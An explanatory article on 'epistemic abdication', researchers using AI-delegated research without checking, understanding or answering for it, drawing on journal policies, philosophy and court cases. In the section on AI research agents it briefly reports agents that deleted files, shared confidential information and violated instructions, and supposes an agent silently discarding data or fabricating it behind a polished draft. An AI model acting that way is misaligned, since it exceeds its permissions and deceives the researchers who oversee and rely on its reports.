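# Epistemic abdication: delegating research to AI without meeting the responsibilities that go with it

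## What is epistemic abdication?

Epistemic abdication is handing research to an artificial intelligence (AI) system and using the result while failing to meet a responsibility that came with the task, such as checking the sources or being able to explain the conclusion. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and the grounds for it. The phrase has no settled definition or agreed origin, and most writers on the subject speak of delegation, verification or accountability instead, so any definition of it is partly a proposal.

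A researcher needs a literature review for her paper, the part that tells readers what earlier work found and where the new study fits. In version A, she asks a language model for a draft, opens every source it cites and checks that the synthesis follows from them. In version B, a colleague who knows the field writes the review and accepts responsibility for it. In version C, she pastes the model's draft into her manuscript and submits it without reading it.

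A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. The resulting text can read like a good literature review and still be false. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes output that often looks just like a human judgement but comes from a process that is not a form of judging. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), a model that invents plausible answers where it lacks evidence can score the same on standard benchmarks as one that declines to answer. In a literature review, the model may produce a fabricated reference, which is a citation to a work that does not exist. Some systems retrieve outside documents while they write, as *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*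 (2026) describes, but a real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

### Delegation, responsibility and discharge

Delegation means giving a task to another person or system to do on one's behalf. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way for AI agents (systems that carry out several steps on their own), as the user transferring authority to execute the task. Definitions differ on whether duties or accountability are transferred too. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that in contract law, delegation transfers the duties themselves. Under the American Nurses Association's definition, which the accountancy body ICAEW quotes in *the art of delegation*, the delegator hands over the performance of an activity but remains accountable for the outcome. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes a transfer of responsibility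 and accountability in its definition, and allows the receiving party to be an AI system.

How we judge the researcher's case depends on this disagreement. If delegating the task also transferred every responsibility that goes with it, she would have none left to neglect in version C.

A responsibility here is something a person owes in connection with a task, such as examining the evidence or answering a reader's questions. Meeting it means doing what it requires, which takes more than being named on the paper. Mirończuk (2026) makes this distinction for scientific claims in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, where responsibility is substantive, and not just nominal, only if the contributor keeps enough access to the reasons the claim depends on. In version C, the editors know whom to write to, but she couldn't tell them why any of the sources is there.

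A person can also meet these responsibilities without redoing the work. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes how its author delegated an entire mobile application to several AI collaborators and never read the code. He knew what the app had to let users do, and why. The collaborators explained each implementation choice and sent screenshots of what they had built, and he could test whether each workflow in the specification worked. When the text on one screen was too small, he gave the correction as a principle, with the reason that a user has one second to read the screen, and held later choices to it. This is one man's account of his own project, and he could have missed any fault that the workflows didn't expose. But it does show a person meeting a responsibility by understanding the purposes and checking the evidence, while leaving the execution to others.

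### The test

A case counts as epistemic abdication when all four of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody delegates a research task.
2. A responsibility attaches to the task.
3. Neither the delegator nor anyone able to take the responsibility over meets it.
4. Somebody uses the result, or presents it to others, anyway.

Version A fails the third condition because the researcher does the checking herself. Version B also fails it, because her colleague can take over the responsibility and does. Version C satisfies all four conditions. The definition would also cover a professor who signs an assistant's unread draft, but the concept is most useful for AI, which can do the work but, on most accounts, cannot take on the responsibility.

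Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, arrive at a similar rule and write it as a formula. For a claim *g*, let P(g) = 1 if a researcher presents the claim as warranted, let V(g) = 1 if the required human-controlled check is complete, and let R(g) be the set of identifiable humans who take responsibility for presenting it. Then:

P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

O(g) measures the share of the work done by models, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The rule doesn't depend on O(g), so the presenter has the same obligations regardless of who or what produced the claim. In version C, P is 1, V is 0, and R is not empty, at least on paper, so a rule that required only a named author would allow this case. The opposite failure can also happen, as when an assistant checks every citation and then leaves the project, and nobody who remains will answer for the review. Stoyanov and Ilieva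 offer the condition as necessary but not sufficient. A completed check may show that a claim lacks support, and presenting it would then be wrong for a different reason.

Epistemic abdication requires delegation. If the researcher writes the review herself from half-remembered abstracts, she still fails her readers, and Stoyanov and Ilieva apply the same principles to all-human work, but "carelessness" already describes that failure. Failure through delegation deserves a separate word because it comes about differently. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* argues that generative models shift the work of evaluation onto the user and make it easier to omit. Someone with a finished draft may not notice the gaps in her memory that she would keep running into if she wrote the review herself.

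Leaving an AI output unread is epistemic abdication only if the person had a responsibility to do more, so a hobbyist who skims a summary and forgets it doesn't qualify. Mirończuk helps to show when more is owed by separating routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which a model's output becomes a basis for a substantive choice, interpretation or justification. Asking a model for candidate references can stay routine if the author doesn't treat the list as exhaustive and assesses each source herself. It becomes cognitive once she relies on the list to determine which sources count, even if the prompt and the list are identical.

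If the test ignored whether anyone meets the responsibility, versions A and B would both count as abdication, as would most research by more than one person. If it ignored whether the output is used, the researcher would count as abdicating over a draft she deleted. Stoyanov and Ilieva treat generating unverified material as a legitimate part of exploration. On their account, the failure happens when authors present that material as warranted in a submitted argument, which in effect passes some of their checking to the reviewers.

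### Transferred, waived, excused

A researcher transfers a responsibility when another party who is able to bear it takes it over, as the colleague does in version B. The researcher still has to choose that party well. *Epistemic deferral, gnoseology, and intellectual ethics* includes this in its definition of good deferral, which requires the person who defers to be competent at identifying a reliable source on the subject, usually by recognised marks of expertise such as a professional role.

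Mirończuk thinks a model cannot take over the responsibility, because it cannot understand, justify or defend a claim and is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility. Stoyanov and Ilieva exclude models by definition, since only humans can belong to R(g). Tomašev and colleagues lean towards including them, but they are designing networks of agents that complete tasks for one another, which is quite different from an author vouching for a claim in print. For a literature review, Mirończuk's answer seems right on practical grounds alone, because a reader who disputes a sentence next year needs somebody who can explain why it is there and withdraw it if necessary. Using more models doesn't supply that person, and *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* likewise holds that spreading the work over several models does not diminish the human role. The phrase "anyone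 able to take the responsibility over" allows for a different answer if AI systems change.

In a waiver, the person to whom the researcher owes something releases her from it. For example, the head of her laboratory might ask for a rough overview for Monday's meeting and tell her she doesn't need to check it. He can release her only from what she owes him. If the overview is later used in a grant application, the funder has not released her from checking it.

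An excuse, by contrast, removes or reduces the blame for not meeting a responsibility but leaves the responsibility in place. For example, an employer may require staff to use a tool and give them no time to examine its output. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) discusses such pressures, acceptance through ignorance, and responsibility spread across many people, but does not conclude that people who delegate to automated systems escape responsibility altogether. An excused case still meets the four conditions for abdication. Reserving the word for blameworthy cases may appeal to anyone who hears an accusation in it, but an unexamined review would then stop being an abdication as soon as its author had a good excuse, even though its readers would be no better off.

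### Why the role matters

Whether a person has any responsibility to meet depends largely on what they are doing with the text. Someone who asks a model about the history of glassmaking out of curiosity, and reads half the answer, has neglected no responsibility. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* makes the general point that different people have different epistemic responsibilities, and that on many scientific questions non-specialists meet theirs almost entirely by deferring to others.

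An author has more responsibilities than a private reader, because she asserts things. Many philosophers hold that assertion has its own norm, and on the version that *The knowledge norm of assertion* examines, a person may assert only what she knows. The norm is separate from morality, so someone who asserts something she doesn't know in order to save a life acts well but still breaks it. The author of version C breaks it without any such excuse. Her citations also distribute credit, so she can wrong people in a way that a private reader can't. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* observes that careless citing credits ideas to the wrong people and reveals a poor grasp of the scholarship, and that the misattribution harms underrepresented researchers most.

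Students have a different responsibility, which is to understand the work they submit. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes a student who submits a fluent essay but cannot explain its central claim. Perhaps nobody will ever rely on the essay for information, but the university reads it as evidence of understanding that the student lacks. One person can also move between these roles. The researcher may read a model's summary out of interest without taking on any responsibility for it, but she becomes responsible for it if she later pastes it into her paper.

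### Awareness and degree

Epistemic abdication need not be deliberate, though the word suggests it, because none of the four conditions mentions a state of mind. If a researcher sincerely believes that the product checks its own citations, it is still true that nobody has examined the review, but her belief bears on blame. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination from genetically modified crops, sets out the philosopher FitzPatrick's account of when ignorance is culpable. Roughly, it is culpable when one could reasonably expect the person, given her abilities and opportunities, to have taken steps that would have corrected it, and she failed to through weakness of will or some other culpable fault. A working academic in 2026 would struggle to show that nobody could have expected her to know about fabricated references, though a first-year student with a badly labelled tool might be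 able to.

Requiring awareness would also exclude a very common pattern in which people abdicate without ever deciding to. Yao observes that abdication often appears as a series of reasonable local decisions. For example, a teacher drafts feedback with a model because the class is too large, or a manager accepts generated summaries because there are too many meetings.

Abdication can vary in degree across a literature review, which contains dozens of claims. Stoyanov and Ilieva make V(g) binary, so the required check for a single claim is either complete or not, and they suggest measuring the quality of the examination separately. Mirończuk asks for understanding and justification of each claim rather than of the paper as a whole. A researcher who opens thirty of her forty sources has therefore abdicated over less of the review than the researcher who wrote version C. Shallow checking is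 harder to classify because how deep a check must go depends on the claim. Reading only the abstract may be enough to support the statement that a study took place, but it will rarely support a criticism of the study's method.

### The word and its neighbours

American courts distinguished delegating from abdicating long before language models existed. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids Congress to abdicate its essential legislative functions or transfer them to others. Such duties are non-delegable, meaning that they stay with their holder whoever does the work. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather Co.* (1957), a judge had referred whole cases to a master, an outsider whom a court appoints to help with particular duties. The Court found this little less than an abdication of the judicial function, and it accepted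 neither a crowded calendar nor the complexity of the cases as a justification. Three years later, in *Rogers v. Societe Internationale Pour Participations Industrielles et Commerciales Sa G*, an appeals court wrote that a judge who had also used a master did not abdicate, and noted that he expected the parties to come back to the court about the master's rulings. *La Buy* and *Rogers* differ in much the same way as versions C and A.

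*Polin v. Dun & Bradstreet Inc* raises the question of waiver. An appeals panel found that a referral to a master was an abdication, although neither party had objected. The full court then reheard the case and sent it back to the trial court.

Management writing has the same contrast. In *Did I Delegate or Did I Abdicate?*, Spain (2017) defines delegating as entrusting a task or responsibility to another person, and abdicating as failing to fulfil a duty. Yao applies the distinction to AI under the heading "Delegation Without Abdication". He is mainly concerned with institutions, and with whether people can still set goals, ask for reasons and contest decisions once delegation has become normal. Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026) also write about institutions. In *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*, they use the term "organized immaturity" for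 what language models may bring to universities.

Epistemic abdication is most easily confused with epistemic deference, which concerns belief. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should weigh the output of a reliable AI system along with their own reasons, rather than let it replace them. Either deference or abdication can occur without the other. The curious reader may defer completely and leave no responsibility unmet. The researcher in version C need not have deferred to the model about anything, since she never read what it wrote.

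## Which responsibilities remain with the person who delegates research?

Journals agree that authors remain responsible for work they delegate to AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, both reject AI systems as authors because AI cannot take responsibility for the work. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* therefore makes humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. COPE (2023) holds authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, "even those parts produced by an AI tool". The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, reaffirmed the principle in August 2026, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

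In practice, a researcher who is responsible for the content has seven duties: choosing a suitable task to delegate, protecting confidential material, verifying the result, understanding what supports it, answering for it, crediting sources and disclosing the use of AI.

### Before the work starts

A researcher should delegate only work that the system can do reasonably well and that she, or somebody she can ask, can judge. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, warn that scientists may be tempted to delegate more than is warranted. They also cite tests in which agents built on language models could reach correct results without reasoning scientifically, so success on one problem may be poor evidence that an agent will succeed on the next.

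Suppose a biologist has a model run a type of statistical analysis that he has never studied. The output includes a warning that the estimates did not converge, meaning that the software never settled on a stable answer. He doesn't understand the warning and reports the numbers anyway. His mistake was to delegate the analysis without arranging for a statistician to check it, and reading the output more carefully wouldn't have helped. He didn't need to be able to do the analysis himself, since, as Mirończuk points out, overseeing a delegated result doesn't require the ability to produce it from scratch.

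A person who delegates research to AI also remains responsible for keeping confidential material private. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* treats a submitted manuscript as its authors' privileged communication, so reviewers and editors should not upload it to a system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a public chatbot without that agreement fails in this duty as soon as she sends it, before there is any output to check. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who uploads transcripts of interviews given in confidence.

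Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, is stricter. Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* reproduces his initial guidelines, which count any upload of a submission to an AI tool as a violation, on the grounds that such services keep the files and train on them. Richard Chappell objected in the comments that users can switch training off, and that a single document affects a model too little to harm the document's author. Kenny Easwaran replied that an AI company might well want an early look at certain researchers' work, though he thought this irrelevant to well over 90% of philosophy papers. ICMJE's wording handles the disagreement better because it would allow a reviewer to use a system that runs on her own computer and sends nothing out.

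A reviewer who uploads a paper to an AI, throws the summary away and writes her own report has still breached confidentiality. She hasn't committed epistemic abdication, though, because she never used the summary.

### Checking, understanding and answering

Researchers must verify AI output because, according to ICMJE, it often sounds authoritative even when it is incorrect, incomplete or biased. The check has to suit the claim, and Stoyanov and Ilieva list bibliographic, mathematical, computational, empirical and interpretive checks. Suppose a researcher confirms that all forty references in a model's draft exist and contain what the draft attributes to them. If the draft also gives an average effect of 12%, which the model calculated by averaging percentages from studies of very different sizes, she still has to check that calculation.

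A person can verify the parts of a claim without understanding why it holds. A historian might confirm that five letters exist and that the model quotes them correctly, but still be unable to explain why they show that a minister changed his mind. Stoyanov and Ilieva require anyone who takes responsibility for a claim to understand the essential chain of evidence and inference behind it, though not to reproduce every technical operation. Without that understanding, the historian can't tell whether a sixth letter would weaken the conclusion, or how far he could extend it.

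Researchers must still answer for their claims after publication. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means ensuring that somebody properly investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy or integrity. The reason is partly practical. Resnik and colleagues give the example of a medical product that wins approval on unreliable data. Portmore insists that authors must take responsibility for the assertions, the arguments and the sources they acknowledge or fail to acknowledge, as well as for having used the tool. An author fails in this duty if a reader reports that two figures in a table contradict each other and the author replies only that the model made the table. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, denies that scientific authorship requires anyone to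 answer for a whole paper, but one of the options he offers is to keep responsibility for one's own contribution.

### Credit and disclosure

Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, imagine scholars who ask a chatbot to develop a half-formed argument and put the resulting paragraph in their essay. The paragraph closely follows an obscure paper that Smith published in 1975, which was in the model's training data. The scholars have never heard of Smith, so they don't cite her. It may be wrong both that they get credit for Smith's ideas and that she gets none. Disclosing the use of the chatbot deals with the first problem but not the second. And if García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978, the essay gives readers no way to find the correction.

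Portmore makes a similar point, comparing citing ChatGPT for an objection to citing a colleague who merely told you about an objection the philosopher John Rawls raised. The ICMJE likewise does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source.

How much the researcher can do about this depends on how Smith's idea got into the text. If she gave the model Smith's article herself, Earp and colleagues consider the omission plain negligence. If the model retrieved the article from the web, the source can at least be traced. If the idea came from the model's training, the connection may be invisible to everyone, and they suggest treating the text as a draft and searching the literature for similar work. The duty seems to be to search, since nobody can owe a citation to a paper that no reasonable search would find. A researcher fails in that duty if she pastes in the paragraph without searching,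 but not if she searches carefully and finds nothing, even though Smith still gets no credit.

The rules on disclosure are more detailed. ICMJE asks authors to describe their use of AI in the cover letter and in the paper itself, with writing help in the acknowledgements and help with data or figures in the methods section. Nondisclosure may count as misconduct in some circumstances. COPE's retraction guidelines also list undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation that can justify retraction (Retraction Watch, *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*). Resnik and colleagues support disclosure partly because readers need the information to evaluate and reproduce the research. If a psychologist has a model sort 600 interview answers into categories and writes "we coded the answers", her readers will assume that trained people did it.

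Editors and scholars disagree about whether authors should disclose small uses of AI. Portmore wants authors to acknowledge even light editing by a chatbot, and to put any text they borrow from it in quotation marks. The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected in a comment on the *Daily Nous* post that thesis advisers suggest rewordings all the time, and nobody expects a student to mark each one. Resnik and colleagues would require disclosure only for substantial and deliberate uses. Their threshold fits the reason for disclosure better, because readers need to know whether AI coded the interviews but rarely need to know about changes to punctuation.

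Disclosure can't replace the other duties, and Stoyanov and Ilieva acknowledge this about the disclosure statement attached to their own article. The researcher who submitted an unread literature review could have truthfully disclosed that a model wrote it and that she hadn't read it.

### Three claims and a failed delegation

Stoyanov and Ilieva's rule combines several of these duties. Presenting a claim *g* as warranted, P(g) = 1, requires a completed check, V(g) = 1, and at least one responsible person in R(g), however much of the work the machine did. They apply the rule to three model-generated claims without specifying what the claims are about. Suppose all three concern a drug for high blood pressure, and call the researcher S.

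The claim g₁ is that the drug lowered blood pressure in three trials. S reads the trials and finds that they support it, so V(g₁) = 1. She may now present the claim, and doing so sets P(g₁) = 1 and R(g₁) = {S}. She may also leave it out, because verifying a claim permits her to publish it but doesn't require her to.

The claim g₂ is that the drug works at every age. S completes the check here too, so V(g₂) = 1, but she finds that no trial enrolled anyone over 65, so she cannot present g₂ as it stands. She can write a narrower claim, g₂′, about adults up to 65, but this new claim needs its own verification.

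The claim g₃ is that the drug prevents strokes. Again V(g₃) = 1, and the evidence turns out to be mixed, since two small trials point in opposite directions. S may still report the result if she accurately describes its uncertainty and limits and somebody takes responsibility for it.

V equals 1 in all three cases, but S presents one claim, rewrites another and qualifies the third. V(g) = 1 means only that people carried out the required examination. Anyone who took it as permission to publish would have told patients over 65 that the drug works for them.

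In their case of failed delegation, a model writes a technically convincing section and the researcher checks none of its citations, calculations or central inferences. V stays at 0 however good the section is. They see a similar failure when a researcher accepts a complicated inference without examining its steps closely enough. Their remedy is an "epistemic record", in which the system writes down its intermediate claims as it works, g₀ → g₁ → … → gₙ = g. The researcher follows these claims in order and asks for missing premises where she needs them. If she can't see why one step leads to the next, she needs to examine the inference further.

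Stoyanov and Ilieva concede that a model's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its conclusion. This matters less than it might seem for checking a proof or an argument, because the researcher has to decide whether each step is valid, and she can do that without knowing how the model arrived at it.

### A name without control

A professor might first see a paper an hour before the deadline, after a model has done the analysis and an assistant has completed every required check. The assistant doesn't want to be named, so the professor agrees to take responsibility. This satisfies the formula, since V is 1 and R contains the professor, but he had no say in the question or the method and no time to ask for a correction.

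Stoyanov and Ilieva exclude this case with a further requirement, kept outside the formula, which they call guidance control, a term from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The responsible researcher must be able to intervene throughout the work, and to approve, correct, repeat or reject it in response to reasons. They describe this using the Plan–Do–Check–Act cycle from quality management, in which machines may carry out all of the "Do" stage but the researcher keeps control of the other three.

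Control matters even if the assistant's checks were good, because the point of naming a responsible person is to tell readers who judged the machine's output before it was published. The professor exercised almost no judgement and would have signed a worse paper just as readily. ICMJE's authorship criteria reflect a similar concern, since general supervision of a research group is not enough to make someone an author.

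Stoyanov and Ilieva don't say how much control is enough, and they leave how to measure its strength to future work. A professor who read two drafts and asked for one extra analysis would be harder to classify.

### Authorial warrant

According to Mirończuk, a scientist needs authorial warrant for the claims in her contribution, meaning the capacity to understand, justify and defend them. She could lack it even if she had full control of the text and approved every paragraph. The practical test is whether she can reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. Mirończuk contrasts research with what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "distant writing", in which a person specifies the requirements, curates the text that a model generates and remains accountable for the finished literary work. A novelist might work this way without having to defend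 each sentence as true.

An author can have warrant for most of the claims in a paper and lack it for one. Mirończuk's distinction between routine and cognitive delegation helps to find that claim. Suppose a model returns forty papers on sleep and memory. The researcher opens all of them, discards nine and also searches a database, because her review has to be comprehensive. This is routine delegation, because the model suggested papers and she decided which ones to include.

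Now suppose she gets the same forty papers from the same prompt, reads them all and describes each one accurately. She then adds that nobody has studied the question in children, because none of the forty did. She has warrant for her descriptions but not for the claim about children, which depends on the list being complete. Her only reason to think it is complete is that the model produced it. Adding that claim makes this cognitive delegation, but the disclosure "I used a model to find references" would be equally accurate with or without it.

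Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation but requires an evaluation that suits the task. Here, a proper database search for studies of children would probably be enough.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Stoyanov and Ilieva's formula concerns whether people completed a process, while Mirończuk asks whether a person retained a capacity. An editor can inspect the records of a process, but people can complete every step and learn very little. A capacity shows mainly when the person is questioned, and Mirończuk admits that a single exchange may not reveal its absence. He also says that nobody has yet validated his proposals for cultivating or assessing it.

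The two accounts usually lead to the same conclusion, but they can differ when one person checks the work and another signs it. Suppose a model analyses a clinical dataset and chooses a method for dealing with missing values. The lead author asks a statistician to check it. He tests the method's assumptions, reruns the analysis and finds it sound, then declines authorship and moves to another job. A reviewer later asks the lead author why she used this method and not a simpler one. She can describe the statistician's check, but she can't say why the method suits the data.

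She satisfies the formula, since V = 1 and she belongs to R. Stoyanov and Ilieva also allow her to rest her judgement partly on the results of appropriate verification. But they expect her to understand the essential inferences, so a strict reader might say she has broken the commitment that comes with membership of R, though the formula has no term for that. On Mirończuk's account, she clearly lacks warrant for the claim, because she cannot defend the choice of method that shaped the result.

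Mirończuk seems right about this case, because the reviewer asked a reasonable question and nobody named on the paper can answer it. But he requires each contributor to have warrant only for the claims in their own contribution, so the lead author doesn't have to retrain as a statistician. She could ask the statistician to join the paper and take responsibility for the analysis. Under ICMJE's rules, authors are already expected to know which co-author is responsible for which part.

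Disagreement in the other direction is milder. A mathematician skims a model's paragraph about a theorem she proved herself, sees that it states the theorem correctly and submits the paragraph without opening the papers it cites. The required check is incomplete, so V = 0, although she could defend the theorem. Mirończuk would grant that she has warrant for the theorem but would still want her to check the citations.

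### When an agent runs the whole project

These duties are harder to meet when an AI research agent carries out most of a project. Resnik and colleagues begin their review in *Frontiers in Genetics* with a scientist in the near future who assigned a project to an agent two weeks ago. The agent has now collected and analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist is pleased with it, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it.

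According to the review, scientists who use such agents have a duty to oversee and manage them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and be accountable for the research afterwards. Resnik and colleagues recommend supervising the agent as if it were a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who will make some mistakes and need critical feedback. The scientist in their story falls well short of this. The agent may have discarded data or dropped an experiment at any point in the two weeks, and a polished draft could leave that out.

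Resnik and colleagues demand close supervision of AI agents, though one could object that constant supervision defeats the purpose of an agent designed to work alone. They answer that efficiency should not come at the expense of rigour and accountability, and they point to agents that have deleted files, shared confidential information and violated instructions. They allow that some work, such as molecular screening, might become highly automated, and their demand is partly a judgement about how new these systems are.

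Researchers who delegate work to an agent must disclose its role in more detail than if they had used a chatbot to polish some sentences. They should give the system's name and version and state exactly what it did, such as whether it designed the experiments or only executed them. Accountability includes answering other scientists' questions, sharing data and code, correcting or retracting the paper, and responding to allegations of misconduct. Resnik and colleagues hold the human scientist morally responsible if the agent fabricates data.

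Resnik and colleagues recognise that holding scientists fully responsible for what an AI does in their research may look harsh, since we don't usually hold a senior scientist fully responsible for a student's misconduct. They answer that otherwise nobody would be responsible, but a person doesn't become culpable just because nobody else is. Their better argument is that using AI for research without reviewing the output is reckless, and US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct for recklessness. A scientist who reviewed the work carefully and missed a well-hidden fabrication would still have to correct the record, but it's much less clear that she deserves blame. Resnik and colleagues call for clearer guidance on the difference between reckless and negligent use.

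An agent may also do so much of the work that no human qualifies as an author. ICMJE requires authors to contribute substantially to the study's design or data, and approving a finished draft does not meet that requirement. Resnik and colleagues reject the suggestion that the agent should then be the author. They want people to contribute more from the beginning, and consider auditing the data late or repeating an experiment a less than ideal substitute.

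## How does abdication differ from relying on tools and colleagues?

Researchers constantly rely on work they haven't checked. A biologist takes a square root on a calculator, fits a regression with a statistical package, and puts her name on a paper that includes a co-author's chemistry. She checks none of it, and nobody accuses her of negligence. It isn't obvious why pasting in a language model's literature review would be any worse.

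The objection is right that she doesn't have to check everything herself, but she needs a good reason to rely on what she hasn't checked. She knows that calculators do arithmetic correctly and that her co-author ran the experiments and can explain them. She may have no comparable reason to rely on a language model's review that she hasn't read. She can sometimes get one by testing the model on the task, which makes using it much more like using a calculator.

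### Reasons to rely on an instrument

A researcher can write down 37.2°C from a laboratory thermometer without understanding how the sensor works if they know how reliable the thermometer is. Its working range is printed on the case, a technician calibrates it against ice water and boiling water, and other laboratories have used the same type for years. When one breaks, it usually shows a blank screen or an absurd number.

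The range matters because a device can do well on every case tried so far and fail on slightly different ones. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina imagines an AI system that tells wolves from wolf-like dogs with a high success rate. Every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, and the system identifies wolves by the snow. Someone who uses it to decide whether to adopt an animal could take home a wolf because the system mistook it for a dog in a picture taken on grass. The user didn't know that the success rate was accurate only for pictures like the training pictures.

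Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, turned this kind of reliance into a theory, which they call computational reliabilism. They were writing about computer simulations, which can involve so many steps that no human could follow them all. If a scientist had to survey every step, she could never be justified in believing a simulation's results. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, S is a person, p is a claim about a simulation's results, and m is a reliable simulation:

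If m leads S to believe p at time t, then S is justified in believing p at t.

A reliable process has to do more than succeed once. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A bad machine may produce one good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good too. For simulations, this becomes:

P(next result is right | reliable simulation) > P(next result is right | unreliable simulation that was lucky once)

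On Goldman's theory, a process only has to be reliable, whether or not anybody can show that it is. Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge a simulation reliable. On their view, a researcher couldn't defend her use of an untested model by pointing out that it happened to be reliable.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons. The first combines verification, which shows that the program correctly solves the mathematical model, with validation, which compares the results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, the search for results that very different models share. For example, two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other dividing the population into a grid, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10% on how many people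 would fall ill. The third is a history of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge. Expert knowledge alone is usually weak because experts can be idiosyncratic, although climate scientists have to rely on it where data are scarce. Durán and Formanek also warn against moving a method that has worked well in one field into a completely different one.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that high accuracy isn't enough to justify believing a model's output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, with about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that this result doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances and the network's only input was faces. He therefore also looks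 for a connection with established science, and for testing and debate among other researchers.

Durán adds that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. A researcher who wants to rely on a language model has the same problem, because she can learn little from its score on a general benchmark about how often it misdescribes papers in her field. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) accordingly treats reliability as specific to a task and to the kinds of cases in which people use the system for it.

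### Reasons to rely on a colleague

Researchers don't calibrate a co-author as they would an instrument, but Hardwig (1985) explains in *Epistemic Dependence* why relying on a co-author can still be rational. Suppose A has evidence for a claim p and B doesn't. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for example because he knows that A has the right training and has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig insists that B's reasons show only that A knows what she is talking about and are not evidence for p itself.

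He illustrates this with a particle physics paper by 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they needed. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and a physicist who refused to believe anything he hadn't verified would never reach the forefront of his field.

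Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose a language model writes that a certain drug doesn't cross the placenta. If it cites a study that supports the sentence, the chain ends with the people who ran the study. If it cites nothing, or gives a fabricated reference, the researcher may be relying on a chain that doesn't end with anyone who has the evidence. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* denies that a model can be a genuine witness, since it has no subjective understanding. The paper also discusses basing trust instead on indicators that a system gives correct results in the relevant domain. A chain can end in a reliable process, as it does with the thermometer, but then the researcher needs some evidence that the process is reliable.

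Colleagues can also be held accountable, which Hardwig says little about. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes the widely accepted view that collaborative science needs trust as well as reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. A chemist who makes up a result risks her career, which gives her co-authors some protection. Koskinen argues that no existing account, including Durán and Formanek's, easily fits both this need for trust and the use of AI systems whose workings nobody understands.

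*Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trust, and gives the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. *Living with Uncertainty* replies that developers can be held responsible for opaque systems, and that purely human research also leaves some uncertainty about its conclusions.

The AlphaFold2 reply seems right about AlphaFold2, because researchers can compare its predictions with structures measured in the laboratory. It doesn't show that they can rely on a model in the same way for a literature review, which can rarely be checked against a known correct answer. The point about developers is weaker, because a developer can explain how the company trained and tested the model but can't tell a reader why the review left out a particular trial.

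### Five points of comparison

Calculators, colleagues and language models differ in five main ways: how often they go wrong on the task, whether the user would notice, whether they do one narrow job, whether they can give the real grounds for their answers, and whether they can bear responsibility. The comparisons below describe typical cases and aren't based on measured error rates.

| | Stable error rate on this task | Visible failure | Narrow function | Gives its real grounds | Bears responsibility |
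|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes, close to zero | Often, but a mistyped number may go unnoticed | Yes | Not itself, but anyone can redo the sum | No |
| Statistical package | Yes, for established procedures | Sometimes; it may run an unsuitable test without a warning | Fairly | Yes, if its methods are documented | No |
| Database search | Fairly, for a fixed query and database | Irrelevant papers are obvious, missing ones aren't | Yes | Yes, the query and the index | No |
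| Research assistant | Varies, but a supervisor can learn it | Often, since he can say that he is unsure | No | Usually | Yes |
| Language model | Only where somebody has tested it | Often not | No | Not dependably | No, on most accounts |

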